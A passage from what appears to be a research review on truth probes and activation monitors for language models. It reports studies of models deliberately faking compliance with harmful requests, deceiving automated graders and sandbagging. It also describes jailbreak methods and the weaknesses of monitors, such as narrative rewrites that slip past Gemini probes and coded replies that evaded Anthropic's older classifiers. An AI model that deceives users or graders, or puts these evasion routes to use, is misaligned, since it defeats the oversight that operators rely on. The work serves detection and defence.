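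Lampinen and colleagues suspected that this probe had learned which answer the model considers appropriate, the same ambiguity that affects probes trained only on truthful contexts. So they added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data and kept the factual answer as the label. A probe that tracked the appropriate answer would get all of these examples wrong. When they chose which layer to read, they also checked that the probe could classify held-out generic questions within the conversations they planned to study. If the probe then fails on questions about a conversation's topic, the conversation's length or strangeness alone is unlikely to be the cause.

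### Two conversations that invert their own topics

One conversation was part of a published exchange about a model's consciousness. The other was a role-play in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Gemma had written neither, but the researchers replayed both as though it had. In both, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly constant, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative.

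Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage of Gemma's answers, not the probe's, that were correct.

| Questions | No prior context | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not reported |
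| Chakras | 77.8 | not reported | not reported | 0 |

The chakra conversation also affected the model's answers about itself, which is unsurprising after it had called itself a god. The change was therefore limited to certain subjects, but not to chakras alone.

The chakra result is better evidence about falsehood than the consciousness result. The consciousness question set counts a model's denial that it has experiences as the factual answer, but whether language models have experiences is disputed. A shift on those questions might only be a change in how the model describes itself. Lampinen and colleagues included the chakra conversation partly because its answers should be less ambiguous.

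The topic readings were already inverted when factuality first became readable, at about layers 24 to 26, roughly a third of the way through the network. They remained fairly similar in later layers. But in models that had learned to give false answers to certain people, probes on middle layers often still recovered the correct answer, and only later layers matched the false output. The chakra conversation shows no stage at which the model represents the correct answer before overriding it.

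The effect might have been an artifact of replaying text that Gemma didn't write, so the researchers also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, changing the user's messages only where its replies required it. The topic readings inverted again. The researchers did not repeat this test for the chakra conversation.

### Arguments, corrections and stories

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the factuality readings swung back and forth depending on which side the model was speaking for. The researchers also added a final exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the user says the model has been under evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. This correction moved the topic margin much of the way back, but not above zero. It also lowered the margin for generic facts, although the model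 still answered 94.8 percent of them correctly.

Fiction changed the readings much less than the conversations did. The readings barely moved after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after one about a language model that becomes conscious and has the same name as the model being tested. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models adapt more when the context gives them a role than when it presents something as invented. With only two stories, it is hard to separate this effect from differences in topic, or from the fact that a narrator doesn't make the claims in its own voice.

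They attribute the inversions to role-play rather than to a change in what the model knows or believes. The argument between the two copies is their best evidence, since a lasting change of belief should not reverse with every change of speaker. But role-play is compatible with a change in representation, because the role may determine which answers the model represents as factual. A monitor with a fixed probe would misclassify the chakra answers whether the cause is role-play or a change of belief.

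This distinction matters more for deciding what counts as a knowing falsehood. One of the criteria of Hollinsworth and colleagues defines a model's belief as the answer it gives in a neutral context. By that criterion, a chakra claim that Gemma rejects in an empty context is a knowing falsehood even when it scores as true along the factuality direction. A truth probe and a behavioural test of belief can therefore give opposite results for the same sentence.

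Larger models changed more. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but somewhat weaker inversions, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little reliable change, perhaps because it uses context less. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day reversal, but it answered only 52.2 percent of the consciousness questions correctly with no conversation, so there was no reliable baseline for measuring a change. The evidence from long conversations therefore comes from a single model family.

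### What opposite-day training leaves open

Training the probe on opposite day follows the remedy in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, so the later inversions probably don't occur because the probe simply tracks the prescribed answer. Lampinen and colleagues also found similar inversions in both conversations with the original probe, which was trained without opposite day, so opposite-day training neither causes nor removes them.

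The direction might track what the character played by the model believes. On opposite day, a speaker says that the Earth is larger than the sun but still believes that the sun is larger. The test can therefore distinguish a direction that tracks truth from one that tracks the expected answer, but not from one that tracks the speaker's belief. In the chakra conversation, the speaker apparently believes the claims, so a direction that tracked the speaker's belief would pass the opposite-day test and still invert on chakras. Von Klinski and colleagues tested probes for this confounder with the character Nora.

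Their own probe mostly ranked true answers above a character's false ones in the same model, Gemma 3 27B, which is a reason to take the possibility seriously. But that probe read a later token, and the characters came from a system prompt. The length of the conversation, the choice of token or the training data could explain the different outcomes. Running both probes on both sets of material would help separate these explanations.

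A new probe could be trained on generic and topic questions together, within several conversations, and then tested on a new conversation. If a single direction classified both kinds of question correctly, the truth would still be linearly decodable, and suppressed knowledge would again be a plausible explanation. Training a probe only on chakra questions at the end of the conversation would be inconclusive, because it could succeed even if every reading had reversed.

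The choice of training labels can also affect a probe's readings of claims that are not plainly true or false. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, kept the activations of 16 models fixed and retrained a probe after changing which statements counted as true. Adding statements about invented, unfamiliar things to the "true" group flipped up to 40 percent of the probe's judgments about word definitions. Adding statements from well-known fiction flipped at most 8.2 percent. Readings on questions about chakras and machine consciousness may also depend on where the probe's boundary lies, but this wouldn't explain why they change during a conversation while the probe stays the same.

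The two main conversations show that an inversion can happen, but not how often it happens or which subjects are most vulnerable. Asking more questions about the same conversations would not help much, because the answers all depend on the same preceding text. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge the small number of conversations and explain that each one needs its own set of questions. They also note that asking a question might change the role the model is playing.

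### Steering with the opposite effect

The factuality readings are taken after the answer, so they can't show what caused it. For the steering experiments, Lampinen and colleagues built another direction from activations at the token before the answer, where it predicts whether the correct answer is "Yes". With no prior conversation, pushing along this direction made Gemma more likely to say "Yes" to questions about both topics. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to say "No", but after the consciousness conversation it still made "Yes" more likely.

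This shows that an intervention tested on short prompts can backfire in a long conversation, and that a check that succeeds in one conversation may fail in the next. It doesn't establish that the inverted factuality readings affect behaviour, because the two directions come from different tokens and measure different things.

### How earlier statements affect later readings

Context can shift truth readings in much shorter texts too. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how a probe's reading of a hypothesis depends on a premise before it. A description of four children playing in water, for example, should make it more probable that the children are wet. With $p(h)$ as the probe's probability for the hypothesis alone and $p(h; q^{+})$ as its probability after the premise, the premise effect is

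$$PE = p(h; q^{+}) - p(h).$$

One of their probes, trained on school science statements without premises, gave the hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 in Llama 2 7B. The average rose to 0.78 after supporting premises and fell to 0.24 after contradicting ones. These shifts are reasonable, but replacing the premise with random characters changed the probability 1.04 times as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise changed it 0.90 times as much. Including premises in the probe's training data reduced these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58.

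Some of the change in the readings during a long conversation could therefore come from the mere presence of other text. This effect is unlikely to explain the chakra result, because the same conversation left the readings for generic facts largely unchanged.

Schouten and colleagues also found a possible way for a false claim to influence later ones. When they shifted Llama 2 13B's representation of a premise towards "false", the probability of the hypothesis that followed from it fell by up to about ten percentage points. What a model represents as true at one point thus affects what it represents as true later, and these effects might accumulate over many turns. A comparison of two versions of OLMo 7B suggests that training a model to follow instructions makes it more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

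Simply asserting a false fact, however, may not change what the model represents as factual. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, placed false facts in a labelled field of the system prompt and examined Qwen3-8B with a Jacobian lens. This works like the logit lens, but it first applies a linear map that estimates how an activation at a middle layer will affect the final layer. In the lens output for the original model, words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared much more strongly than when the prompt contained no false fact, so the model still registered the claim as false. When the original model went along with the claim, it almost always named the prompt as the source.

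Sutradhar and Roger then fine-tuned the model on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the prompt each time. Afterwards, a new false fact in the same field no longer produced more signs of falsity than a true one. On simple questions, the share of answers that followed a new fact without citing the prompt rose from 9 percent in the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000.

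The contrast between the original Qwen model and Gemma in the chakra conversation fits the role-play account, since a stated fact doesn't require the model to speak as someone who believes it. But the comparison is loose, because Qwen3-8B is smaller and the lens detects words of disbelief instead of comparing true and false answers. In the main test, the original model was also reading text written by the fine-tuned one, although readings from the prompt alone gave similar results.

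### Changing opinions and drifting personas

Larger commercial models also change their answers as context accumulates. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for a position, had them debate, read or do research, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 percent of cases after ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety requests, and in 72.7 percent when a partner used information to persuade it. Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its positions after reading political texts, without any attempt to persuade it.

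The safety requests came from a jailbreak dataset, and the researchers chose ones that one model accepted and another refused. Some of the changes therefore concern whether to comply rather than what is true. The models' actions also changed, though not always to the same extent. When the researchers had GPT-5 choose between tools that implied different positions, 40.6 percent of its choices shifted after debate. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, stated positions changed within the first few rounds of persuasion, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

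Geng and colleagues attribute the effect of reading more to the texts' overall framing than to particular facts. In one test, they blanked out the 200 sentences most relevant to each of ten survey topics, and Grok 4 still changed its position in 90 percent of cases after reading conservative texts. But it also did so in 90 percent of cases when it read only those sentences, so the relevant passages may be sufficient on their own. The experiments measured only outputs, so they can't show whether GPT-5 represented its new positions as true or was just agreeing with its partner.

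A model's internal activations can move away from its usual assistant persona during a conversation. To measure this, Lu and colleagues subtracted the average activation for fully adopted roles from the average for the default assistant. They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness, even without jailbreak attempts. One of the two conversations that inverted Gemma's factuality readings was also about consciousness.

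The latest user message predicted much of the model's position on this axis ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77), but little of the change since its previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10). A role can therefore shift quickly, as it did in the argument between the two copies. In one conversation, a prompt had given Qwen the role of a broker of insider information. Requests for ordinary explanations gradually moved it back towards the assistant role, and it then refused the next harmful question about half the time.

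Drift also makes harmful replies more likely. In a two-turn test, the model first answered a harmless question in a role and then received a harmful request. The further its first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often it complied, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. The demon role produced more harmful replies than the angel role, though both were about equally far from the assistant persona. Harmful questions drew harmful replies in 65.3 to 88.5 percent of attempts when combined with prompts designed to change the persona, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when asked alone.

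Lu and colleagues could reduce this effect by preventing the activations from moving too far from the assistant. With $v$ as the assistant direction, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ as the lowest permitted value, they replaced each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\, 0).$$

If $\tau$ is 2 and the activation's component along $v$ is 0.5, the formula adds 1.5 units of $v$. If the component is already above 2, the formula leaves the activation unchanged. Applying the formula at several layers cut harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on tests of ability.

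The assistant axis measures which persona is active, not whether a statement is true, so drift along it doesn't imply that factuality readings have inverted. An experiment could test whether the role causes the inversion by holding Gemma near the assistant persona during the chakra conversation. If the topic margin stayed positive, that would support a causal role for the persona. If the margin still became negative, the content of the conversation would be the more likely cause.

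## False answers given in place of the harmful ones requested

A model can appear to comply with a harmful request but give a wrong or useless answer. If it does so on purpose, it must have registered both that the request is harmful and that its own answer is false. A deliberate error is hard to prove, because researchers often can't safely check the details of an answer about weapons or poisons, and a model could write the same text by mistake.

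### Three reasons for a wrong answer

A jailbroken answer may be wrong because the model falsified it, because the attack impaired the model's ability to answer, or because the model never knew the right answer. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) concludes that many apparent jailbreaks are hallucinations, and proposes checking not only whether the content is toxic but also whether it is accurate and would work. Such checks can show that an answer is wrong, but not which of the three causes made it wrong.

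Asking a harmless question that requires the same knowledge can help identify why an answer is wrong. The table shows the results expected if a wrong answer had only one cause.

| Cause | Harmless equivalent, asked plainly | Harmless equivalent, inside the same jailbreak | Truth probe on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate falsehood | Correct | Correct | Marks it as false |
| Ability lost under the attack | Correct | Wrong | No mark |
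| Ignorance | Wrong | Wrong | No mark |

Asking the harmless question plainly is a version of the neutral test that Hollinsworth and colleagues use to establish belief.

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison with multiple-choice questions. In one example about computer security, the model chose the right option when asked plainly and a wrong one when the user mentioned wanting to get into someone else's account. But the system prompt also differed, giving the model the role of a security expert only in the plain version.

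These questions belong to a larger set on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which every model lied in more than 76 percent of cases. That rate covers the whole set, which also includes chess puzzles and other harmless tasks, so it is not the rate for harmful questions. Even with both answers available, it was hard to determine why a model had made an error. A GPT-5 judge reviewed the labels for all the kinds of lie that Hopkins and colleagues studied, and changed about a quarter of the labels. They take this as a sign of how hard it is to tell deception from confusion. They also point out that a prompt can change what a model believes, so two contradictory answers don't necessarily include a lie.

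### Accuracy lost to the attack

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how much ability a jailbreak costs. They took questions with known answers, mostly school mathematics and multiple-choice biology, and made models refuse them. One method was a system prompt that forbade the topic, and another was fine-tuning on refusals. With the system prompt, Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6 percent of the mathematics problems. They then applied eight jailbreaks and compared the accuracy of the resulting answers with that of the original model:

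$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{original}}}.$$

If the original model solves 90 percent of the problems and the jailbroken one solves 45 percent, the tax is 0.5, or half the original accuracy. The 45 percent covers only the questions on which the jailbreak got past the refusal, so refusals don't raise the tax.

The tax, or loss of accuracy, differed greatly between attacks that prevented refusals about equally well. Filling the context with examples of compliance reduced accuracy only slightly. PAIR and the related attack TAP, which use another model to rewrite the prompt, reduced it far more, and the largest loss on mathematics was 92 percent. This may be because the rewriting garbled the question. To prevent this, the researchers told the attacking model in some runs to change only the text around the question. Since the best jailbreaks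 recovered nearly all of the original accuracy, learning to refuse had not destroyed the models' ability to answer.

A wrong answer under PAIR is therefore weak evidence of deceit. But a high tax doesn't rule out deceit, because the tax measures only accuracy, which would also fall if the model falsified its answers.

To test models with ordinary safety training, Nikolić and colleagues built the EvilMath dataset. They used GPT-4o to reword school math problems to involve weapons or other harmful subjects without changing the arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8 percent of them. A parallel set, UnicornMath, uses mythical creatures, potions and gemstones in the same problems. The researchers kept an EvilMath problem only if the model being tested could solve the UnicornMath version, which largely rules out ignorance and unfamiliar wording as reasons for failure. If the model then gets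 the harmful version wrong without a jailbreak, the remaining explanations are that it falsified the answer or that the harmful subject disrupted its reasoning.

### Models that choose to fake compliance

In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found that some leading models tend to answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong or harmless in practice. They call this strategic dishonesty. These answers deceive the user, unlike fake news written on request.

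A summary on the website Paper Notes describes how *Strategic Dishonesty* measured the preference. A system prompt told more than 80 models that they could not be honest, helpful and harmless all at once when answering a harmful request. It gave examples of faking an answer, refusing and complying. Each model reasoned in a scratchpad, chose one of these options and wrote its reply.

Many of the leading models faked answers, but closely related models differed. Grok 3 rarely faked, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 often did. More capable models were not significantly more likely to fake (a correlation of 0.21 across 41 models). The researchers found that the differences were not explained by the kind of post-training, the use of reasoning or a general tendency to lie.

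This test measures which option a model chooses when a prompt lists all three, not how often it fakes an answer to an ordinary jailbreak. Because the prompt also presents the request as harmful, the choice can't show that the model would have recognised the harm on its own.

### Graders that accept the false answers

To test the automated graders that decide whether a jailbreak has worked, Panfilov and colleagues told models to write replies that looked harmful but were safe and deliberately flawed. They removed outright refusals and ran the rest through eight graders, including HarmBench, WildGuard and StrongREJECT. All eight misclassified fakes as harmful, and fakes from more capable models scored higher. StrongREJECT and HarmScore are designed to rate an answer's usefulness separately from whether the model complied, but they made the same error, even with GPT-5 mini as the judge. Llama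 Guard appeared to do best only because it also missed many genuinely harmful answers.

Published success rates for jailbreaks may therefore include answers that would be useless to an attacker. This depends on the fake answers actually being flawed. The models were told to include a flaw, but non-experts and weaker models could not check the technical content. If a model accidentally gave correct instructions while trying to write a fake, the answer would have been harmful, and the graders would have been right to label it harmful.

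### When models could not lie on request

An earlier model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, often gave correct solutions by accident when asked for false ones. In *Large Language Models Are Involuntary Truth-Tellers*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked it for both correct and deliberately false solutions to 100 questions from each of four tests of mathematics, logic and common sense. The "false" solutions were right almost as often as the honest ones. In one case the model correctly added 1/2 and 1/3 to get 5/6, then identified a correct step as the mistake and gave the same sum, 5/6, as the correction.

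The fallacy failure attack exploits this weakness by asking for a fake but convincing version of a harmful procedure. The model may treat the request as harmless because it asks for something untrue, but then give the true procedure. The attack produced more harmful output than four earlier methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Vicuna 7B. It did worse on Llama 3 8B, which tended to refuse any request for false content, even a fallacious proof of a mathematical theorem.

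Zhou and colleagues describe the model as leaking a true answer that it believes to be false. If so, the answer would count as a knowing falsehood even though it is true. But their only evidence is the model's text. In the fractions example, the model called a step wrong without identifying an error in it, which looks more like following the requested format than expressing a belief.

The attack results are also less certain than the arithmetic results, because GPT-4 rated how harmful the answers were, and later experiments showed that stronger graders accept convincing false answers as real. Some of the procedures counted as true in 2024 may therefore have been false.

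Newer models are better at producing falsehoods on request. Llama 3.1 8B mislabelled simple statements nine times out of ten when Long and colleagues told it to, though reversing a label is much easier than inventing a plausible derivation. Panfilov and colleagues provide a better comparison because their models had to write a whole convincing answer. More capable models were better at deceiving graders with their fakes, and on problems with known answers, the models made errors they could otherwise avoid. The 2024 failure therefore looks more like a limitation of early models than a general inability to lie.

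### Reading the false answers from activations

Panfilov and colleagues then used linear probes to look for signs of dishonesty in the models' activations. They followed a method from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), in which the training data pairs each factual statement with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to be deceptive. A logistic regression learned to predict which instruction was present from the activations over the statement, and the researchers averaged its outputs over all the tokens of a new reply to get a dishonesty score. The training data contained no fake answers to harmful requests.

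In three models with about 32 billion parameters (QwQ, Qwen3 and a Nemotron model), the probes flagged between 99.6 and 100 percent of the fakes and 0.5 to 4.8 percent of replies to ordinary requests from a standard set called AlpacaEval. But the fakes all concerned harmful subjects and the ordinary replies did not, so a probe that detected dangerous content would have done just as well.

EvilMath provides a better control, since every problem has a harmful theme and a known answer. Panfilov and colleagues compared correct answers with "new incorrect" ones, meaning errors that appeared once the models had a reason to give false answers. They report the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged answers that were false and the share of false answers that the probe flagged. For example, a probe that flags 80 of 100 false answers and also flags 20 correct ones has an F1 of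 0.8, because both shares are 0.8.

The probes had F1 scores above 0.75 on large models but failed on small ones. Their average was only 0.49, slightly better than the scores of GPT-5 (0.47) and GPT-4.1 nano (0.44), which read the models' written reasoning. Those two monitors often succeeded because the models had openly written down their plan to deceive. They would have much less evidence if a model didn't do so, though the probes might still detect the deception.

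The EvilMath result makes ignorance an unlikely explanation for the errors, and a harmful subject alone can't explain the probe's success. But the probe might have detected the instruction to deceive instead of the false answer, as might the probes that Casademunt and colleagues applied to censored models. To address this, the researchers fine-tuned QwQ-32B to give wrong answers to harmful mathematics problems without being told to. The probe still distinguished deceptive answers from honest ones, so it was not responding only to words in the prompt. The fine-tuned model is still an artificial case, because it was trained to lie and did not develop the strategy itself.

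The steering experiments suggest that the direction also affects what the model says. The table gives the share of new incorrect answers on EvilMath.

| Intervention along the probe's direction | New incorrect answers |
|---|---|
| Steering towards honesty | 5% |
| No steering | about 52% |
| Steering towards dishonesty | 96% |

In the test with three options, the model also chose to fake 22 percent less often when steered towards honesty and 27 percent more often when steered towards dishonesty. If the attack or the subject had simply impaired the model's arithmetic, steering towards honesty should not have removed almost all the errors. The result is consistent with suppressed knowledge, but it doesn't show that the steering direction represents the truth of each answer, because a direction for the general decision to deceive could have the same effect.

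These results make EvilMath the strongest evidence so far that a model can register the falsehood in its response to a harmful request. It is less certain that the finding extends to chemistry or biology, because the models could demonstrably do the arithmetic but may not know how to make a particular weapon. A model without that knowledge could still intend to deceive and replace one wrong procedure with another. The probe might then detect the intention even though the model had no true answer to hide.

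Linear probes can also fail on unfamiliar material, as they did in von Klinski and colleagues' compliance test. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* reports testing five linear probes, all of which reversed on at least one unfamiliar dataset. Hollinsworth and colleagues have since trained probes on a much broader collection of falsehoods.

Strategic dishonesty could also serve as a defence. Panfilov and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a system prompt that encouraged fake answers, then attacked it with an algorithm that searches for adversarial suffixes. The suffixes it found produced outputs that HarmBench graded as harmful, but the probe classified 96 percent of those outputs as fake. The experiment had no other check for fakes, so the figure doesn't independently confirm that the outputs were useless. The researchers also warn that encouraging a model to lie to attackers could make it lie in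 other situations.

### Falsehoods that the user requests

When the harmful request is for misinformation, a false answer is a successful jailbreak. These cases are easier to check than weapons instructions because fact-checkers have already investigated many of the claims. Hussain, Zhao and Vincent (2025), in *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs*, used GPT-3.5 to write 109 attacks that ask for false claims about vaccines, an ineffective remedy and the COVID-19 pandemic. They ran each attack three times on each of GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, producing 981 responses. The most common strategy, used in 32 attacks, was to set the request in an alternate reality or adopt another perspective.

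The audit's scoring system separates replies that contain misinformation from those that also affirm it. In early trials, longer replies gave the models more opportunities to add disclaimers, so Hussain and colleagues changed their attacks to request short, authoritative text. A disclaimer is outward evidence that the model can recognise a claim as doubtful while repeating it. The absence of a disclaimer shows much less, because the requested style leaves disclaimers out.

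Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *JailNewsBench*, tested fake news generation on a larger scale, with about 300,000 instructions covering 34 regions and 22 languages. Each instruction includes a real news item from 2020 or 2021 and asks the model to rewrite it with fabricated details for a financial, political, social or psychological purpose. The researchers sent the instruction either alone, with an added statement that the task is to generate fake news, or with one of five jailbreaks, such as a claim that the work is for research. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded for five of the nine models.

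| Model | Instruction alone (%) | Labelled as fake news (%) | With a jailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.2 | 10.2 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 49.8 | 12.5 | 77.6 |
| Claude 4 | 47.3 | 11.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.6 | 18.6 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 69.2 | 19.4 | 86.3 |

The drop in the middle column is surprising because the plain instruction already calls for invented details that contradict the source. The models may not recognise the task as harmful until the prompt names it. Or they may recognise both versions as harmful but have learned to refuse mainly when they see words such as "fake news". Comparing harmfulness readings for the two versions would help decide between these explanations.

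The success rates count any reply that is fluent and not a refusal, even if it is factually accurate. Kaneko and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 rate successful replies on eight scales, only one of which measures departure from the facts of the source. The others cover properties such as professional style and potential reach, so the average harmfulness score is a weak measure of how false an article is.

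It can be hard to establish that a fabricated article is false. For *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,880 articles from seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Checking an article with an AI agent cost between 3 and 169 times as much as generating it. Some articles attributed claims to real institutions, and the agent could not verify those claims without experts or unpublished data.

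All three misinformation studies evaluate the models' text, not their activations, so they show that models will write falsehoods on request but not whether the models register them as false. Outside researchers could have read the activations of the Llama and Qwen models, but not those of GPT-5 and the other closed models.

JailNewsBench would suit such an experiment because its prompts include the true story. An article that contradicts that story is what Hollinsworth and colleagues call a contextual falsehood, which researchers can label without finding out what the model learned in training. They could insert either the original detail or the altered one at the same point in a jailbroken article and test whether a probe tells them apart. Half of the tasks in VEX-Bench would be harder to use, because the model must write an article on a topic without being given a source. An invented official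 or statistic may contradict nothing the model knows, so a truth probe might have nothing to detect even if the model registers that it is making things up.

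## Monitors that read the model's activations

A company that runs its own model can attach a probe that blocks a reply, alerts a person or starts a more careful check. Whether this works during a jailbreak depends on why the model complied, because the activations would contain different information under each of the three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | What a monitor can use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
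| Suppressed knowledge | A fixed probe on the activations of the conversation itself | The context may shift every score, so that the old cut-off no longer fits |
| Changed representation | A check in a fresh context, where the model sees the request or claim without the conversation around it | An excerpt may lose its meaning outside the conversation |
| Non-recognition | Only the output, which another model, a person or a practical test can inspect | The inspector has to understand something that the model did not |

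Casademunt and colleagues ran a fresh-context check by having censored models judge their own answers as if another model had written them. This kind of check requires another run of the model, whereas a fixed probe adds almost no computation. An operator also can't know in advance which hypothesis will fit the next attack. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have therefore both tested systems in which a probe screens everything and a language model reads only the cases the probe flags.

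A monitor can look for harmful requests or for falsehoods that the model internally registers as false. The probes built for commercial models target harm, as does Latent Guard, the detector by Zhao and colleagues.

### Anthropic's probe for weapons requests

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks Claude Sonnet 4.5's conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's previous system used one language model to check prompts and another to check replies. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through harmless text, or by having Claude answer in coded language that makes no sense without the prompt. An "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt, was harder to fool but took 50 percent more compute to run.

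A probe adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open Gemma models, a linear probe over all layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

Training such a probe is harder than training one on single statements. Each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to judge the reply while the model is still writing it. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 over the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. To prevent this, the researchers average the probe's raw score over the last 16 tokens, which gives $\bar z_t$ at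 position $t$, and weight the loss at each position by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t / \tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'} / \tau)}.$$

With $\tau = 1$, the value they used, three positions with scores of −2, 0 and 3 get weights of about 0.6, 4.7 and 94.7 percent. The loss therefore depends mostly on the passage that the probe scores highest for harm, and very little on the harmless opening. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting heavily penalises a single high-scoring false alarm, which matters because one alarm is enough to stop a reply.

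Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to jailbreak Claude. With every detector set to refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary chats, about 1.4 percent of the attacks got past the probe. It did better than a small language-model classifier and almost as well as a larger one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifiers' scores than the classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe caught some attacks that the classifiers missed.

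In the final system, the probe runs on every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The verdict then combines both scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's score. The table compares this system with its predecessors.

| System | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and reply | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
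| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then the Haiku classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The refusal rate in the last row comes from a shadow deployment, a trial run alongside live traffic, in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of that traffic to the second stage. In a separate test, people spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the system and found one high-risk vulnerability. Nobody found a jailbreak that made the system answer all eight target questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. The vulnerability rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries, so the ranking of the last three systems is uncertain.

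The probe was trained on another classifier's labels for whole exchanges. Its accuracy shows that Claude's activations contain information about harm during jailbreaks, but not that Claude would judge the exchange harmful. The probe also reads the reply, so it can detect harm that is apparent only there. A probe that reads only the prompt can't detect anything a prefill adds. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) calls this limit structural.

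### Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations on the user's input. False alarms are hard to avoid because harmful requests closely resemble ordinary programming and security work. Prompts can also run to a million tokens, and probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones.

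A simple linear probe averages its score over all $n$ tokens of a prompt:

$$f = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j.$$

If an attack of 100 tokens, each scoring 5, sits inside 900,000 tokens of harmless code that each score −1, the average is still almost exactly −1, so a probe that uses this average misses the attack. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and reports the highest, which in this example would be 5. But the longer a harmless prompt is, the more likely it is that some window will score high by accident.

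The table gives error rates in percent for this probe, two older designs and a text classifier (Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to look for attacks).

| Detector | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks inside a narrative missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1 | 0.5 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
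| Attention probe (learned weights for tokens) | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

The linear probe's failures on long prompts are weak evidence about what Gemini represents, since a different probe on the same layer caught 97 percent of those attacks. The results in the last column are more troubling. They cover attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as natural parts of a narrative, and Kramár and colleagues checked that the rewritten prompts still drew harmful replies. Every probe in the table missed more than 40 percent of these attacks, while the text classifier missed only half as many. The narrative may have weakened Gemini's internal representation of harm, or the probes may never have learned to detect harm in narratives. Training a new probe on narrative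 prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

The two kinds of detector can be combined, with the probe deciding the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones to a text classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probe passed on about 8 percent of prompts, the combination had a lower weighted error than either detector alone, although the error bars were wide. The probe by itself costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the text classifier.

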